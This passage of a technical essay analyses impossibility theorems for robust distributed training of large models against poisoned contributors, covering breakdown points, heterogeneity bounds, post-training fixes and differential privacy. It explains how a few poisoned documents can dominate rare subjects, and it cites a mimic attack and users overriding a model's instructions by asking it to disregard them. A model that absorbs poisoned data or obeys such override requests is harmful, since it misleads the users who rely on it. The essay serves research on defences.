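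The simplest defence comes close to this limit. The server shortens any vector longer than Δ to length Δ, then takes the plain average. The f bad vectors can move the result by at most 2fΔ/n, which is 0.2 per cent of Δ in the example. By Theorem 2, no rule can improve on this by more than a factor of two. The theorem therefore gives little reason for alarm about one round of training, although it does confirm that no rule can eliminate the error.

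The case in the proof is even milder. With one bad user in a thousand, the two possible honest averages are −Δu and about −0.998Δu, which point in the same direction. If the server uses the wrong one, the length of its step is off by about 0.2 per cent, too little to notice.

A small change to the construction makes the problem more serious. Suppose half of the users send −Δu and half send +Δu. If the bad users are in the second half, the honest average is −(f/(n − f))Δu. If they are in the first, it is +(f/(n − f))Δu. The gap is still 2fΔ/(n − f), but the two averages now point in opposite directions, and the server cannot tell which one is correct. An error of 0.1 per cent of Δ is then as large as the honest average. A small bloc has the same kind of influence in an evenly divided vote. Honest gradients also nearly cancel late in training, though they still differ, and a small push repeated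 over many rounds can then move the parameters a long way.

The limit in Theorem 2, f/(n − f) times Δ, depends on the number of parameters, d, only through the assumption that Δ grows like √d. In the abstract of a later talk, *On the security of large AI models*, El Mhamdi (2024) makes a stronger claim, arguing for "an inevitable impossibility of securing AI models without limiting their number of parameters". Theorem 2 supports that claim only if larger models have longer gradients and the server does nothing about their length. If the server caps every vector at length 1, the limit is 0.001 for a model of any size. The drawback is that the cap also shortens honest vectors, which changes the average that the server is trying to find.

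### Disagreement in one direction and in many

In both constructions, the users differ along a single direction. The problem would be different if they differed in a trillion independent directions, because bad users can hide only among honest differences, and the honest differences in any one direction would then be small.

The stricter robustness measure, which uses the largest variance in any single direction, puts a number on this. In the *Trilemma* paper, Allouah and colleagues prove that SMEA, the rule that averages the group of n − f vectors with the least variance in its worst direction, has

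κ = (4f/(n − f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))².

With one bad user in a thousand, κ is about 0.004. Suppose each of d = 10¹² coordinates varies independently among honest users with a variance of 1. By a standard formula for random matrices, the largest variance in any direction is then about (1 + √(d/n))². For n = 10⁹ users that is about 1,060, and multiplying by κ gives a squared error of at most 4.3, compared with 10⁶ in Theorem 2. El-Mhamdi and co-authors do not consider this case. The table extends the calculation to smaller numbers of users. For comparison, it also shows the squared error from using only n people to represent a larger population, which is about d/n.

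| Users | Bad users | Squared error due to bad users, at most | Squared sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 400,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.3 | 1,000 |

In every row, bad users can cause less than one per cent as much error as chance does. A developer who accepts the error from chance has no obvious reason to reject the model because of the error from bad users.

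These figures show what a rule could achieve if somebody could run it. SMEA would have to compare every way of leaving out a million users from a billion, and the number of ways has more than three million digits. Faster filters exist, but results about them usually assume that the clean vectors are stable, which requires many vectors. For vectors with a variance of at most 1 in every direction, Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, gives the number needed as roughly d divided by the bad fraction. That is 10¹⁵ vectors here, a million times as many as the billion users supply. With fewer vectors, the result in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) has an extra term of order √(d log d/n), a slightly larger form of the sampling error. Storage is also out of reach, since a billion gradients with a trillion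 entries each would take up 4 × 10²¹ bytes at four bytes per number.

In another alternative to the case in the proof, a few honest users differ from the rest far more than a typical pair of users do. Allouah and colleagues show that if the honest vectors have total variance G² and no cap on their length, the squared error must be at least of order (f/n)G². With G² = 10¹² and one bad user in a thousand, (f/n)G² is 10⁹, a thousand times the figure that El-Mhamdi and co-authors use. The bound comes from a hard case in which about one honest user in a thousand sends a vector some 30 times longer than is typical. A cap on length would exclude such vectors and remove most of their senders' influence. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* acknowledges that filtering out suspicious vectors may discard minority views.

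Real users surely fall somewhere between these cases. Differences between languages create a few directions with high variance, and users also differ in many small ways in topic and style. Finding out how much of the disagreement lies in the few high-variance directions requires measuring the gradients.

### From averages back to language models

The reduction to averages proves that no method is secure on every learning problem, but it leaves open whether language modelling is one of the problems where security fails. The squared-distance problem is unusual because each user has a different ideal value for every parameter, so no setting is ideal for any two users.

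In a large network, honest users' gradients need not disagree. Suppose one user's loss is (θ₁ − 1)² and another's is (θ₂ − 5)². The parameters (1, 5) give both users zero loss and zero gradients, so there is no disagreement that could hide an attack. If the losses were instead (θ − 1)² and (θ − 5)², with one shared parameter, the two gradients would differ everywhere. The second link of the chain is therefore in tension with the third, because honest users' gradients would all be zero if the model had memorised their data perfectly. Gradients still disagree when users contradict each other about the same thing, when the model lacks the capacity to fit everyone, and throughout training before the fit is reached.

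The two-parameter example also contains what is probably the best argument for the paper's conclusion. Only one user knows anything about θ₁, and everyone else sends a gradient of zero for it. If the server takes the median of each coordinate, the result is zero and the model never learns θ₁. If it lets that one user set θ₁, it must let an attacker do so too. The same holds for any fact that only a few people write about. Suppose a billion documents include a million bad ones, and only ten honest documents mention a certain obscure chemical. The attacker controls just 0.1 per cent of the dataset, but eleven bad documents about the chemical are enough to outnumber the honest ones. To be accurate on rare subjects, a model has to learn from small groups, and some of those groups are hostile. This argument does not depend on high-dimensional geometry, and larger models are exposed to it because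 they can learn more rare things. Its claim is narrower than the paper's, since the damage is confined to subjects with little honest evidence, though the attacker may choose which.

How much accuracy depends on memorising rare examples is partly a theoretical question. The paper cites Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), which considers data with a long tail of rare kinds of example. If a fifth of the test questions concern kinds that appeared exactly once in training, a learner that treats single examples as noise will do badly on that fifth. It will do better if it memorises them, but it will then also memorise some real noise.

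That is an argument for memorising some of the data. El-Mhamdi and co-authors describe large models as designed to memorise their entire training dataset, which does not fit current language models. Morris and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate Llama 3 405B could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about a tenth of a bit per token, far too little to reproduce the text, so the model can memorise only part of its training data and has to generalise about most of it.

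The premise that the data must come from unvetted users has also weakened. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, took about 40 per cent of its training mix from text written by other models and another 15 per cent from web pages that models had rewritten. Its developers report that it reasons on a par with much larger models but still invents facts, which they attribute to its size. So a developer can apparently get much of a model's reasoning ability from data it generates itself, though knowledge of obscure facts still requires parameters and sources. Synthetic text may also be contaminated, because the models that wrote it learned from the web and may pass on what they picked up there.

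Theorem 2 bounds the distance between an estimated gradient and the honest one, but that distance does not determine whether the estimate is safe. The two averages in the proof were 2,000 units apart, and confusing them did no harm. The much smaller bound of 4.3 in the independent case still permits an error of about 2 in a single coordinate where honest values are around 1, which may be enough to matter if the parameter is an important one. Judging whether an error is dangerous requires knowledge of the particular network, which the theorem does not assume.

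### Harmful honest users and fixes after training

El-Mhamdi and co-authors argue that their model is too optimistic, though they expect some readers to call it too pessimistic. Theorem 2 takes the average of honest users as the ideal, so even a perfect defence against bad users would reproduce the flaws in that average. People with genuine accounts also write hate speech, bully one another and spread misinformation, and disinformation campaigns work partly by getting them to do so. The average also underrepresents what the paper calls mute news, important subjects that few people discuss.

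This is a fair point about large models, but it changes the argument. If the honest average is a poor guide to good behaviour, distance from it cannot measure danger, and a theorem about that distance has less bearing on safety than the first half of the paper suggests. The argument then rests on an empirical claim about what people write online.

The assumption that bad users are a minority may also be optimistic. Generative models make it easy to create accounts and fill them with plausible activity. Once half of the contributors are fake, no rule based only on their contributions can give any guarantee. This holds regardless of d, Δ or anything else disputed above.

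Developers do not, of course, release a model as it comes out of its first round of training. They train it further on smaller and more reliable datasets, give it written instructions about how to behave, and test it. The paper calls these "alchemical fixes", after a conference talk in which Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Its complaint is that they come without proofs:

- Further training seems to reduce harm, but a model that behaves well in most settings may still turn out disinformation when somebody prompts it in an unexpected way.
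- Written instructions can fail when a user simply asks the model to disregard them, and in a long conversation they may drop out of the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account.
- Testers cannot try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs. About 15 per cent of each day's Google searches are new. One study that the paper cites found that YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while searches for "climate manipulation" mostly did not, so an auditor who tried only the obvious phrase would have passed the system.
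- A repair may not carry over. A problem with gendered pronouns in machine translation, which developers had fixed for Turkish in 2018, came up again for Hungarian in 2021.

The fixes come with no guarantee, and these examples show that spot checks can miss a lot. But the examples do not show that the fixes fail against poisoning in particular. A method can work even if no one can prove that it does. Theorem 2 also does not apply to a developer who uses reliable data at a later stage, because it assumes the server has no evidence except the users' vectors.

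### Homogeneous data, certification and vetted sources

The paper concedes that training can be secure if a majority of users are honest and each can supply plenty of data drawn independently from the same distribution. The honest gradients then differ only by chance. The guarantee in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) separates error due to chance from error due to lasting differences between workers. Larger batches reduce the first, and the second is zero if all workers hold the same dataset.

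El-Mhamdi and co-authors regard the exception as almost irrelevant in practice, and call the usual assumption of identically distributed data "dangerously unrealistic" for large models. Whether the assumption is unrealistic depends on who the workers are. If a company shuffles its documents and distributes them among thousands of its own processors, the data is nearly homogeneous across processors, so the favourable results do cover a processor that returns wrong gradients. But shuffling does not reduce the differences among the people who wrote the documents, and it spreads any poisoned documents across all the processors.

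Because of this argument, the authors ask regulators to presume that large models break the law until the developer shows otherwise. Independent, well-funded agencies would have to certify models before sale, as they do aircraft and medicines. The authors also call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment of models trained mostly on heterogeneous user data, and they ask scientists to examine conflicts of interest more closely. According to a footnote, Google's approval system had long delayed the paper because one of the authors was also affiliated with the company.

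Regulators approve medicines on the evidence of trials, without proof that they are safe for every patient. If models were certified the same way, the main evidence would be tests and fine-tuning results, which the paper discounts for lack of proof. If certification instead required a theorem covering every attack, Theorem 2 would rule out approval in advance for any model trained on diverse users, including small models. The paper does not say which standard it has in mind.

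The paper's research proposals are easier to reconcile with its mathematics. They include reliable ways to certify who supplies data, and large public datasets of human judgements about how influential AI systems should behave. These would give the server evidence beyond the anonymous vectors, and a fairly modest amount can reduce the error to the limit in Theorem 2. In the proof's example, one user in a thousand is malicious and the limit is 0.001Δ. Under the second story, a vetted user drawn at random from the honest group sends a number with a standard deviation of about 0.063Δ, so the average of 4,000 such users is typically off by 0.001Δ. In the evenly divided case the standard deviation is Δ, and the same accuracy requires about a million vetted users. Both numbers depend on the share of users who are malicious, not the total number of users. With two malicious users in a thousand,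 the limit is twice as large, and about 2,000 and 250,000 vetted users would be enough. The vetted users must be representative of everyone else, and people who volunteer to prove their identity to an AI company may well not be.

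## The fraction of bad workers at which every method fails

Once half of the workers are bad, no method can guarantee a bounded error. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove that certain differences among honest workers lower this limit, in some cases to a tenth or less. Even below the limit, no method can remove all of the error.

### Honest workers who look like attackers

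A worker that sends a strange gradient may be an attacker, or it may be honest and hold unusual, valuable data. The server should ignore the first and learn from the second, but both can send the same gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that rules based on finding a typical gradient can therefore fail even when every worker is honest. If 51 workers send −1 and 50 send +1, the average is about −0.01, but Krum and the median both return −1. The paper also reports a test with 20 honest workers holding different data, drawn from a version of the MNIST digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4 per cent and produced a model that had learned little beyond the most common digits.

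Attackers can exploit this by copying one honest worker, so that its data count several times over. No filter can recognise the copies as malicious, since an honest worker sent the same gradient. With 5 bad workers out of 25, this "mimic" attack cut Krum's accuracy to 37 per cent when the workers' data differed, compared with 90 per cent under the same attack when their data were alike.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound that quantifies this difficulty. Suppose G² again caps the variance of the honest gradients, now at every setting of the parameters. Then for every method there is a problem on which the honest loss stays above its minimum by at least order (f/n)G²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the honest loss curves. The bound holds however many gradients the workers compute. Momentum does not remove this kind of error either. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs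 an aggregation rule that makes robust gradient descent minimise the wrong function, with or without momentum.

### Disagreement that stays and disagreement that grows

A fixed cap on the variance is too restrictive even for fitting a straight line. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest workers, one parameter and the loss ½(θx − y)². The first worker's only data point is x = 1, y = 0, so its gradient is θ. The second has x = 0, y = 1, so θ doesn't affect its loss and its gradient is always zero. The average gradient is θ/2, and each worker differs from it by θ/2, so the variance is θ²/4. This is 25 at θ = 10 and 250,000 at θ = 1,000, and no fixed cap G² holds for every θ.

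They use a more flexible measure instead, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which researchers had already applied to distributed training without attackers. It requires that for every θ,

average over H of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² × ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²,

where ∇Lᵢ is worker i's gradient and ∇L_H is the average honest gradient. At the best parameters ∇L_H is zero, so G² has to cover whatever disagreement remains there. B² limits how fast the disagreement may grow as the average gradient gets longer. In the two-point example the squared average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

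### The theorem

Theorem 1 in *Robust Distributed Learning* concerns honest losses that form a smooth bowl with curvature of at least μ. If G is above zero, a method can be (f, ε)-resilient on all such problems only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) × fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

When B = 0, the breakdown point is one half, and the error bound has the same form as the one Karimireddy and colleagues proved. The following values are for 100 workers, 10 of them bad, with G = μ = 1.

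| B² | Breakdown point | Smallest error a method could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.016 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 0.031 |
| 7 | 11.1% | 0.125 |
| 8 | 10% | None |

The number of bad workers is the same in every row, but the problem goes from nearly harmless to hopeless as the differences among the honest workers change.

### Three groups of workers

The proof uses three groups of workers with quadratic losses, where z is some point away from zero:

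- f workers have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², a steep bowl centred on z.
- n − 2f workers have the loss (1/(2K))‖θ‖², a shallow bowl centred on 0.
- f workers have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖², a steep bowl centred on 0.

Either of the two steep groups could be the bad one. If the workers centred on 0 are bad, the best parameters for the honest workers lie between 0 and z. If the workers centred on z are bad, the best parameters are 0. The server sees the same losses in both cases.

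For the row with B² = 4, the losses are 2.5(θ − 0.9)² for ten workers, 0.25θ² for eighty and 2.5θ² for the last ten. The honest optimum is either 0.5 or 0, depending on which group of ten is bad. The server's best choice is 0.25, which raises the honest loss by ½ × 0.25², or 0.031, in either case.

At B² = 8 the shallow bowls can be completely flat. Ten workers have the loss 4.5(θ − z)², ten have 4.5θ², and the other eighty don't care what θ is. The honest optimum is now exactly z or exactly 0, and the server has ten workers' word against ten. Since z could be a million, no bound on the error is possible. (Allouah and colleagues keep the middle bowls very slightly curved and let z move away as the curvature shrinks, which comes to the same thing.)

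The flat bowls also explain where the formula comes from. Among the 90 honest workers, ten have gradient g and eighty have a gradient of zero. The average is g/9 and the variance is 8 times the square of that average, so the definition allows this arrangement only when B² is at least 8. If B² is smaller, the eighty workers' bowls can't be flat, and their slope limits how far apart the two possible answers can be.

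More generally, suppose k honest workers have evidence about a parameter and the other honest workers have none. Then B² is at least (n − f − k)/k, and at that value the condition for breakdown, f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²), simplifies to f ≥ k. Every method therefore fails when there are at least as many bad workers as honest workers with evidence. If only ten honest documents out of a billion mention the obscure chemical, the breakdown point is ten bad documents, or one hundred-millionth of the data.

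Such a tiny breakdown point does not mean that ten documents can ruin a whole model. The theorem's losses rise without limit as θ moves away from the optimum, so an attacker can make the average loss arbitrarily large by making the model fit a few workers badly. If each document's loss could rise by at most 20, ten documents would add at most 0.0000002 to the average over a billion documents.

### What existing rules guarantee

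Allouah and colleagues also prove an upper bound for gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule in place of the average. As long as κB² is below 1, the error after many rounds is at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)).

A rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would tolerate every share of bad workers below 1/(2 + B²), with an error exactly four times the lower bound. But Allouah and colleagues knew of no such rule, and the difference between this κ and those of known rules matters most near the breakdown point.

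*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists a κ of 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule that limits the influence of distant vectors. With 10 bad workers out of 100, this is 0.29, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.125. The upper bound then covers B² up to 3.5, although Theorem 1 rules out a guarantee only when B² is 8 or more. At B² = 3, the rule's guaranteed error is 1.0, forty times the lower bound of 0.025. Krum's κ is at least 1.20 for the same numbers of workers, so its upper bound doesn't cover any B² above 0.83. When B² is between a rule's limit and 8, the rule may still work, but this analysis doesn't guarantee it.

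Disagreement also slows training. The convergence rate contains the factor 1 − κB². In the example with B² = 3, this factor is one-seventh, so the proven upper bound on the number of rounds is about seven times as large. Whether any method could avoid this slowdown is an open question.

For convex losses, B² never needs to exceed 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If L_max is 100 times μ, the formula gives a B² of 199 and a breakdown point of about 0.5 per cent. This is a worst case, and a particular problem may have a much smaller B². Accelerated methods need fewer rounds but have tended to tolerate a smaller share of bad workers. Gaucher and colleagues estimate that plain gradient descent tolerates a share of order μ/L in the worst case, where L is the largest curvature of the average honest loss, while their accelerated method tolerates a share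 of order (μ/L)^1.5. Ignoring constants, those shares are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent when L is 100 times μ.

### Ten workers with one digit each

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point on MNIST with an extreme division of the data, in which each of ten honest workers held images of a single digit. Between one and nine bad workers joined them and reversed the sign of their own gradients. The workers trained a logistic regression model, a simple convex classifier, for 500 steps. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing followed by one of four rules: the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors).

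All four combinations failed once bad workers made up more than a quarter of the total. With ten honest workers, this happened when a fourth bad worker raised the fraction from 23 to 29 per cent. The old limit of one half could not explain these failures, but a breakdown point of a quarter would follow from B² = 2.

The experiment gives the formula only limited support. Four combinations failed against one attack, but they might have failed because their κ is too large, and a better rule might have succeeded. The estimate of B² also could not have shown that the experiment had passed the breakdown point. To get G and B, Allouah and colleagues trained the model without attackers, drew a straight line from the trained parameters to a point where every parameter was 10,000, and measured the disagreement at 101 points along it. They then chose the pair that gave the smallest error bound, but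 searched only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, where the bound becomes infinite.

In a second test, on least-squares regression with one data point per honest worker, the measured errors followed the shape of the upper bound. But when more than a quarter of the workers were bad, the bound was larger than the loss before training, so it was not useful.

### G and B for a language model

The MNIST estimates come from a small convex model and can't be used to predict the values for a language model. A developer could measure the disagreement during a real run by recording each contributor's gradient. The proof of the upper bound uses the inequality only at the parameters that training visits, so the developer would not have to check it at every setting.

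The results would still allow more than one choice of G² and B². Suppose the variance among contributors is 13 when the squared average gradient is 4, and 5.5 when it is 0.25. These measurements fit G² = 5 and B² = 2, which gives a breakdown point of 25 per cent. They also fit G² = 13 and B² = 0, which gives a breakdown point of 50 per cent but a larger error when few workers are bad. A run with 30 per cent bad workers is beyond the breakdown point for the first pair and below it for the second. Exceeding the breakdown point for one pair therefore does not show that a particular run will fail.

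Allouah and colleagues also give a version of the bound for non-convex losses. No method can guarantee that the squared length of the honest workers' gradient will be below ¼ × fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). The hard cases for this version are still quadratic losses.

### Making honest workers agree

If G is zero, the lower bound on the error is also zero. This happens when one setting of the parameters is ideal for every honest worker, for example because the model is large enough to fit all their data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then reaches the exact optimum despite bad workers if B² is below n/(60cf), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. They consider a G of zero typical in practice. But with a tenth of the workers bad and c = 1, B² must be below 0.17, far below the limit of 8. Current language models also lack the capacity to memorise all their training text, so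 G is unlikely to be zero for them.

A small B would also help, because it brings the breakdown point back towards one half. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of B for regression instead of assuming it. In its setting, every worker's inputs have the same spread in every direction, and each worker draws τ new examples in every round. Moving the parameters then changes all the workers' expected gradients by the same amount, so the disagreement between workers grows only through chance differences between batches. B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, and with large enough batches training can tolerate any share of bad workers below one half. G does not shrink to zero, because the workers' true parameters may differ.

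The assumption about inputs excludes both the hard case in Theorem 1, where most workers have no evidence about the parameter in dispute, and the two-point example, where one worker's input is always zero. People who write about different subjects are closer to these cases than to Toso and colleagues' setting. Their result also requires very large batches. The required τ grows at least with the square of the number of input variables, so a thousand variables require roughly a million new examples per worker per round, though a sharper proof might need fewer.

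*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reduces disagreement in classification by changing the loss. Each worker weights its examples so that every class counts for a set share, whatever the mix of classes in its own data. If the workers' data differ only in that mix, their gradients become more alike as they collect more examples. The method cannot help a worker that has no examples of some class, such as the workers in the MNIST experiment. Bad workers can also distort the target shares, and in the paper's analysis they do the most damage by putting all their weight on the class that is rarest among honest workers.

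### Trusted data at the server

Like the earlier impossibility proofs, Theorem 1 does not cover a server with trustworthy data of its own. Suppose that, in the example with flat bowls, the server obtains 50 examples drawn at random from the honest workers' data. The chance that none comes from the ten honest workers with information about θ is (8/9)⁵⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, and one informative example is enough to determine whether the answer is z or 0. But the server needs more trustworthy data when a smaller share of it is informative. If ten honest documents in a billion mention the chemical, the server would need about 100 million trustworthy documents to expect to find one that does.

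The clean data must also be of the right kind. Gaucher and colleagues study a server with an auxiliary loss whose curvature is close to that of the honest loss. Their method uses this auxiliary loss to reduce the number of communication rounds, but the lower limit on the final error does not change. This is because, in the proof of Theorem 1, the honest loss has the same curvature whichever steep group is bad, so even exact knowledge of the curvature would not let the server locate the minimum.

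A server that holds the entire training set can defend itself much better, because it can give the same examples to several workers and check that their answers match, as honest answers should. Karimireddy and colleagues cite training in a public cloud and volunteer computing as typical cases of this setup. Copying data this way protects against faulty or dishonest machines, but not against documents that somebody poisoned before the server collected them.

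### A separate model for each worker

Another way around the theorem is to give up on a single shared model, since every honest worker can at least trust its own data. In the example with flat bowls, the workers centred on z could use z, those centred on 0 could use 0, and the rest could use anything. Every honest worker would then have zero loss, no matter which workers were bad or how many.

Separate models avoid the impossibility result because they change the goal. Resilience requires one set of parameters to serve all honest workers, and the proof depends on that requirement. With separate models, the workers give up what they could learn from one another. The eighty workers with no evidence about θ do no worse on their present data, but if they ever need the right value, they will have to get it from the others and will face the same tie.

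Most real data fall between these extremes. If a measurement has a variance of 1 across patients, a hospital with 100 patients could estimate the average from its own records with a squared error of 0.01. Joining a shared model would help only if the differences between hospitals and the damage done by bad participants together added less than 0.01 to the squared error. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, the limit would be 0.0001, so it has less reason to accept the risk of joining.

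### Networks without a server

When workers exchange parameters directly, the limit also depends on which workers are connected. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) studies networks in which each worker repeatedly moves its parameters towards those of its neighbours. Let b be the largest number of bad neighbours of any honest worker. Let μ₂ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, a number computed from the connections between honest workers that is small when that part nearly splits in two. The paper proves that a guarantee based on b and μ₂ is possible only if 2b < μ₂.

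If all workers are connected to one another, μ₂ is the number of honest workers and b is the number of bad ones. The condition then requires more than two-thirds of the workers to be honest, as in the Byzantine generals problem. In a network of 100, at most 33 workers can be bad.

A sparser network may tolerate far fewer bad workers. Suppose the honest workers form two groups of 50, and each worker is connected to everybody in its own group and to eight workers in the other. The value of μ₂ is 16, so each honest worker must have fewer than eight bad neighbours. With eight, a worker could receive as many false reports about the other group as honest reports from it. Enlarging the groups would not help, since it would give each worker more honest neighbours but no more links to the other group. Gaucher and colleagues prove more generally that, however many honest neighbours every worker has,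 any given method fails on some network with 2b ≥ μ₂.

One rule reaches the limit exactly, but it would have to know which workers are bad. Gaucher and colleagues propose a practical rule that shortens the largest differences between a worker's parameters and its neighbours' before adding them up. It requires 4b < μ₂, which in a fully connected network allows fewer than one-fifth of the workers to be bad, or at most 19 out of 100. An earlier method's guarantee held only for a share of bad workers up to about 1/(9√h), where h is the number of honest workers, so that share shrank as more honest workers joined.

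Some networks that violate the condition 2b < μ₂ may still be safe, and a different measure of connectivity might show which. Even when the condition holds, one round of communication only brings honest workers closer, on average, to the true average of their starting values. After many rounds they nearly agree, but the errors that bad workers introduce accumulate, and the value they agree on may be wrong. A stricter goal would require every honest worker to end up within the range spanned by the honest starting vectors. With d parameters and f bad workers, repeated exchanges can achieve that only if there are at least (d + 2)f + 1 workers in total, so a model with a billion parameters would need more than a billion workers to withstand a single bad one.

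For training, Gaucher and colleagues assume a fixed cap on disagreement, which is the case B = 0. Theorem 1 still applies when B is larger, because the workers with shallow bowls are honest in both of its scenarios and still cannot tell the scenarios apart without a server. In a fully connected network, the one-third limit is therefore stricter than 1/(2 + B²) when B² is below 1 and looser when B² is above 1.

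## Adding privacy to robustness

A model can harm the people who supplied its data even when all of them are honest, because it may repeat things they wrote in private. El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2022) therefore count privacy as part of security and give it its own theorem. Protecting privacy also interferes with the defences against bad workers, because Krum, trimming and filtering all compare gradients, and the standard way to protect privacy is to add random noise to those gradients.

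Leaving the data on the workers' machines doesn't guarantee privacy. Whoever runs the server can infer sensitive facts from the gradients and sometimes reconstruct training examples. Anyone who can query the finished model can also probe it for memorised text.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a method's outputs. Let M be a training method that makes some random choices, D the data of all users, and D′ the same data without one user's contribution. M has user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set X of possible outputs,

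P[M(D) ∈ X] ≤ e^(ε_DP) × P[M(D′) ∈ X] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break the ratio.

Suppose a model trained without Alice's emails would print her phone number with a probability of one in a million. If ε_DP is 2 and δ is negligible, adding her emails can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million, since e² is about 7.4. If ε_DP is 14, a value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite for Apple's iOS 10, the factor is 1.2 million. The bound is then above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability at all.

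The guarantee also depends on what counts as one unit of data. Some methods protect single messages or words instead of users. If ε_DP is 3 per message and a user repeats a secret in five messages, the simplest calculation gives 15 for the secret, a factor of more than 3 million. More careful accounting gives a lower figure, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this guarantee also weakens quickly. Even user-level privacy covers only what users contribute themselves, so a model can still learn about a child from the parents' emails.

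To average users' vectors privately, a server first caps their length at Δ and then adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, give a sufficient standard deviation for the noise as sΔ/n, where

s = (0.5√ε_DP + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / ε_DP.

For ε_DP = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, s is about 7.3. If 1,000 users each send a number between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0073. In training, the server adds noise in every round, and each round uses up part of the total ε_DP. To keep the same total over T rounds, the server must add noise in each round with a standard deviation roughly proportional to √T.

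### How many users a private average needs

Noise in all d coordinates has an expected squared length of s²dΔ²/n². Kattis and Nikolov prove that no private method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, provided the target error is below a fixed fraction of Δ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a slightly looser version. Without its logarithms and the privacy factor, it puts the squared error at

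dΔ²/n² or more.

They expect Δ² to grow like d, which makes the bound d²/n². They therefore infer that accuracy requires d to be far smaller than n, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

As with Theorem 2, the error looks much less alarming relative to Δ. With d = Δ² = 10¹² and a billion users, the squared error is about 10⁶, or 10⁻⁶ of Δ², so the error is again 0.1 per cent of Δ. Accuracy in this sense requires n to be well above √d, which is only a million here.

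Kattis and Nikolov also explain why their theorem needs a limit on the target error. A method that ignores the data and always answers zero is perfectly private, and its squared error never exceeds Δ². With 1,000 users, the formula d²/n² would give 10¹⁸, a million times the error of answering zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues omit this limit when they state the theorem.

Their inference does hold for a fixed absolute error. *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma* (2022) proves that estimating the mean of certain distributions to within a distance α requires data from at least d/(12αε_DP) people. For a trillion parameters, with α and ε_DP both equal to 1, that is about 83 billion people. But a total error of 1 is an extremely strict standard when it is spread over a trillion entries that are each about 1 in size.

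The figure of 0.1 per cent is too optimistic in other ways. It leaves out s, and including s raises the error to 0.73 per cent of Δ at the values above. Honest vectors may also nearly cancel, and if their average is only 1 per cent as long as Δ, the noise is almost as long as the average. The figure also covers only a single round. If all the users take part in 100,000 rounds, the noise in each round has to be about 316 times larger, or 2.3 times Δ. Training can still make progress because noise from different rounds partly cancels, but each round on its own gives the server very little information.

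### Noise gives attackers cover

So far the server has added the noise, which requires the users to trust it with their gradients. If they don't, each worker has to add noise to its gradient before sending it, and the server then has to look for attackers using only the noisy gradients.

In the earlier example, three honest workers have gradients 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and a Byzantine worker sends −7.0. With f = 1, a trimmed mean returns 0.9. If the honest workers add noise with a standard deviation of 5, they might send 4.9, −5.2 and 3.2. Their average is still 0.97, because the noise happens to nearly cancel. But the trimmed mean drops −7.0 and 4.9 and returns −1.0, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The noise also makes −7.0 harder to recognize as an outlier, because an honest worker now sends −5.2.

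In the *Trilemma* paper, Allouah and colleagues work out what this costs. They consider n workers with m examples each, and a server that follows the procedure but tries to learn about the workers' data. The privacy guarantee protects one example at a time. For squared-distance losses, they prove that the error is at least of the order of

d/(ε_DP² n m²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε_DP² m²) + (f/n) × G²,

apart from logarithms. G² again caps the variance among honest workers.

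Most of this follows from the size of the noise. To hide one example among m, a worker needs noise with a variance v of about 1/(ε_DP² m²) in each coordinate, after averaging over the rounds. The average of the noise from n workers has a squared length of dv/n, which is the first term, the error due to privacy alone. The noise also raises the variance among honest workers by v in every direction. With a good aggregation rule, attackers can cause an error of about f/n times the largest variance in any direction, so the noise adds (f/n)v, the second term. The last term is the error due to attackers when privacy isn't required.

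The table gives the three terms, without constants and logarithms, for 100 workers (10 of them bad), a million parameters, ε_DP = 1 and G² = 0.1. The vectors have length at most 1, so always answering zero would give a squared error of at most 1.

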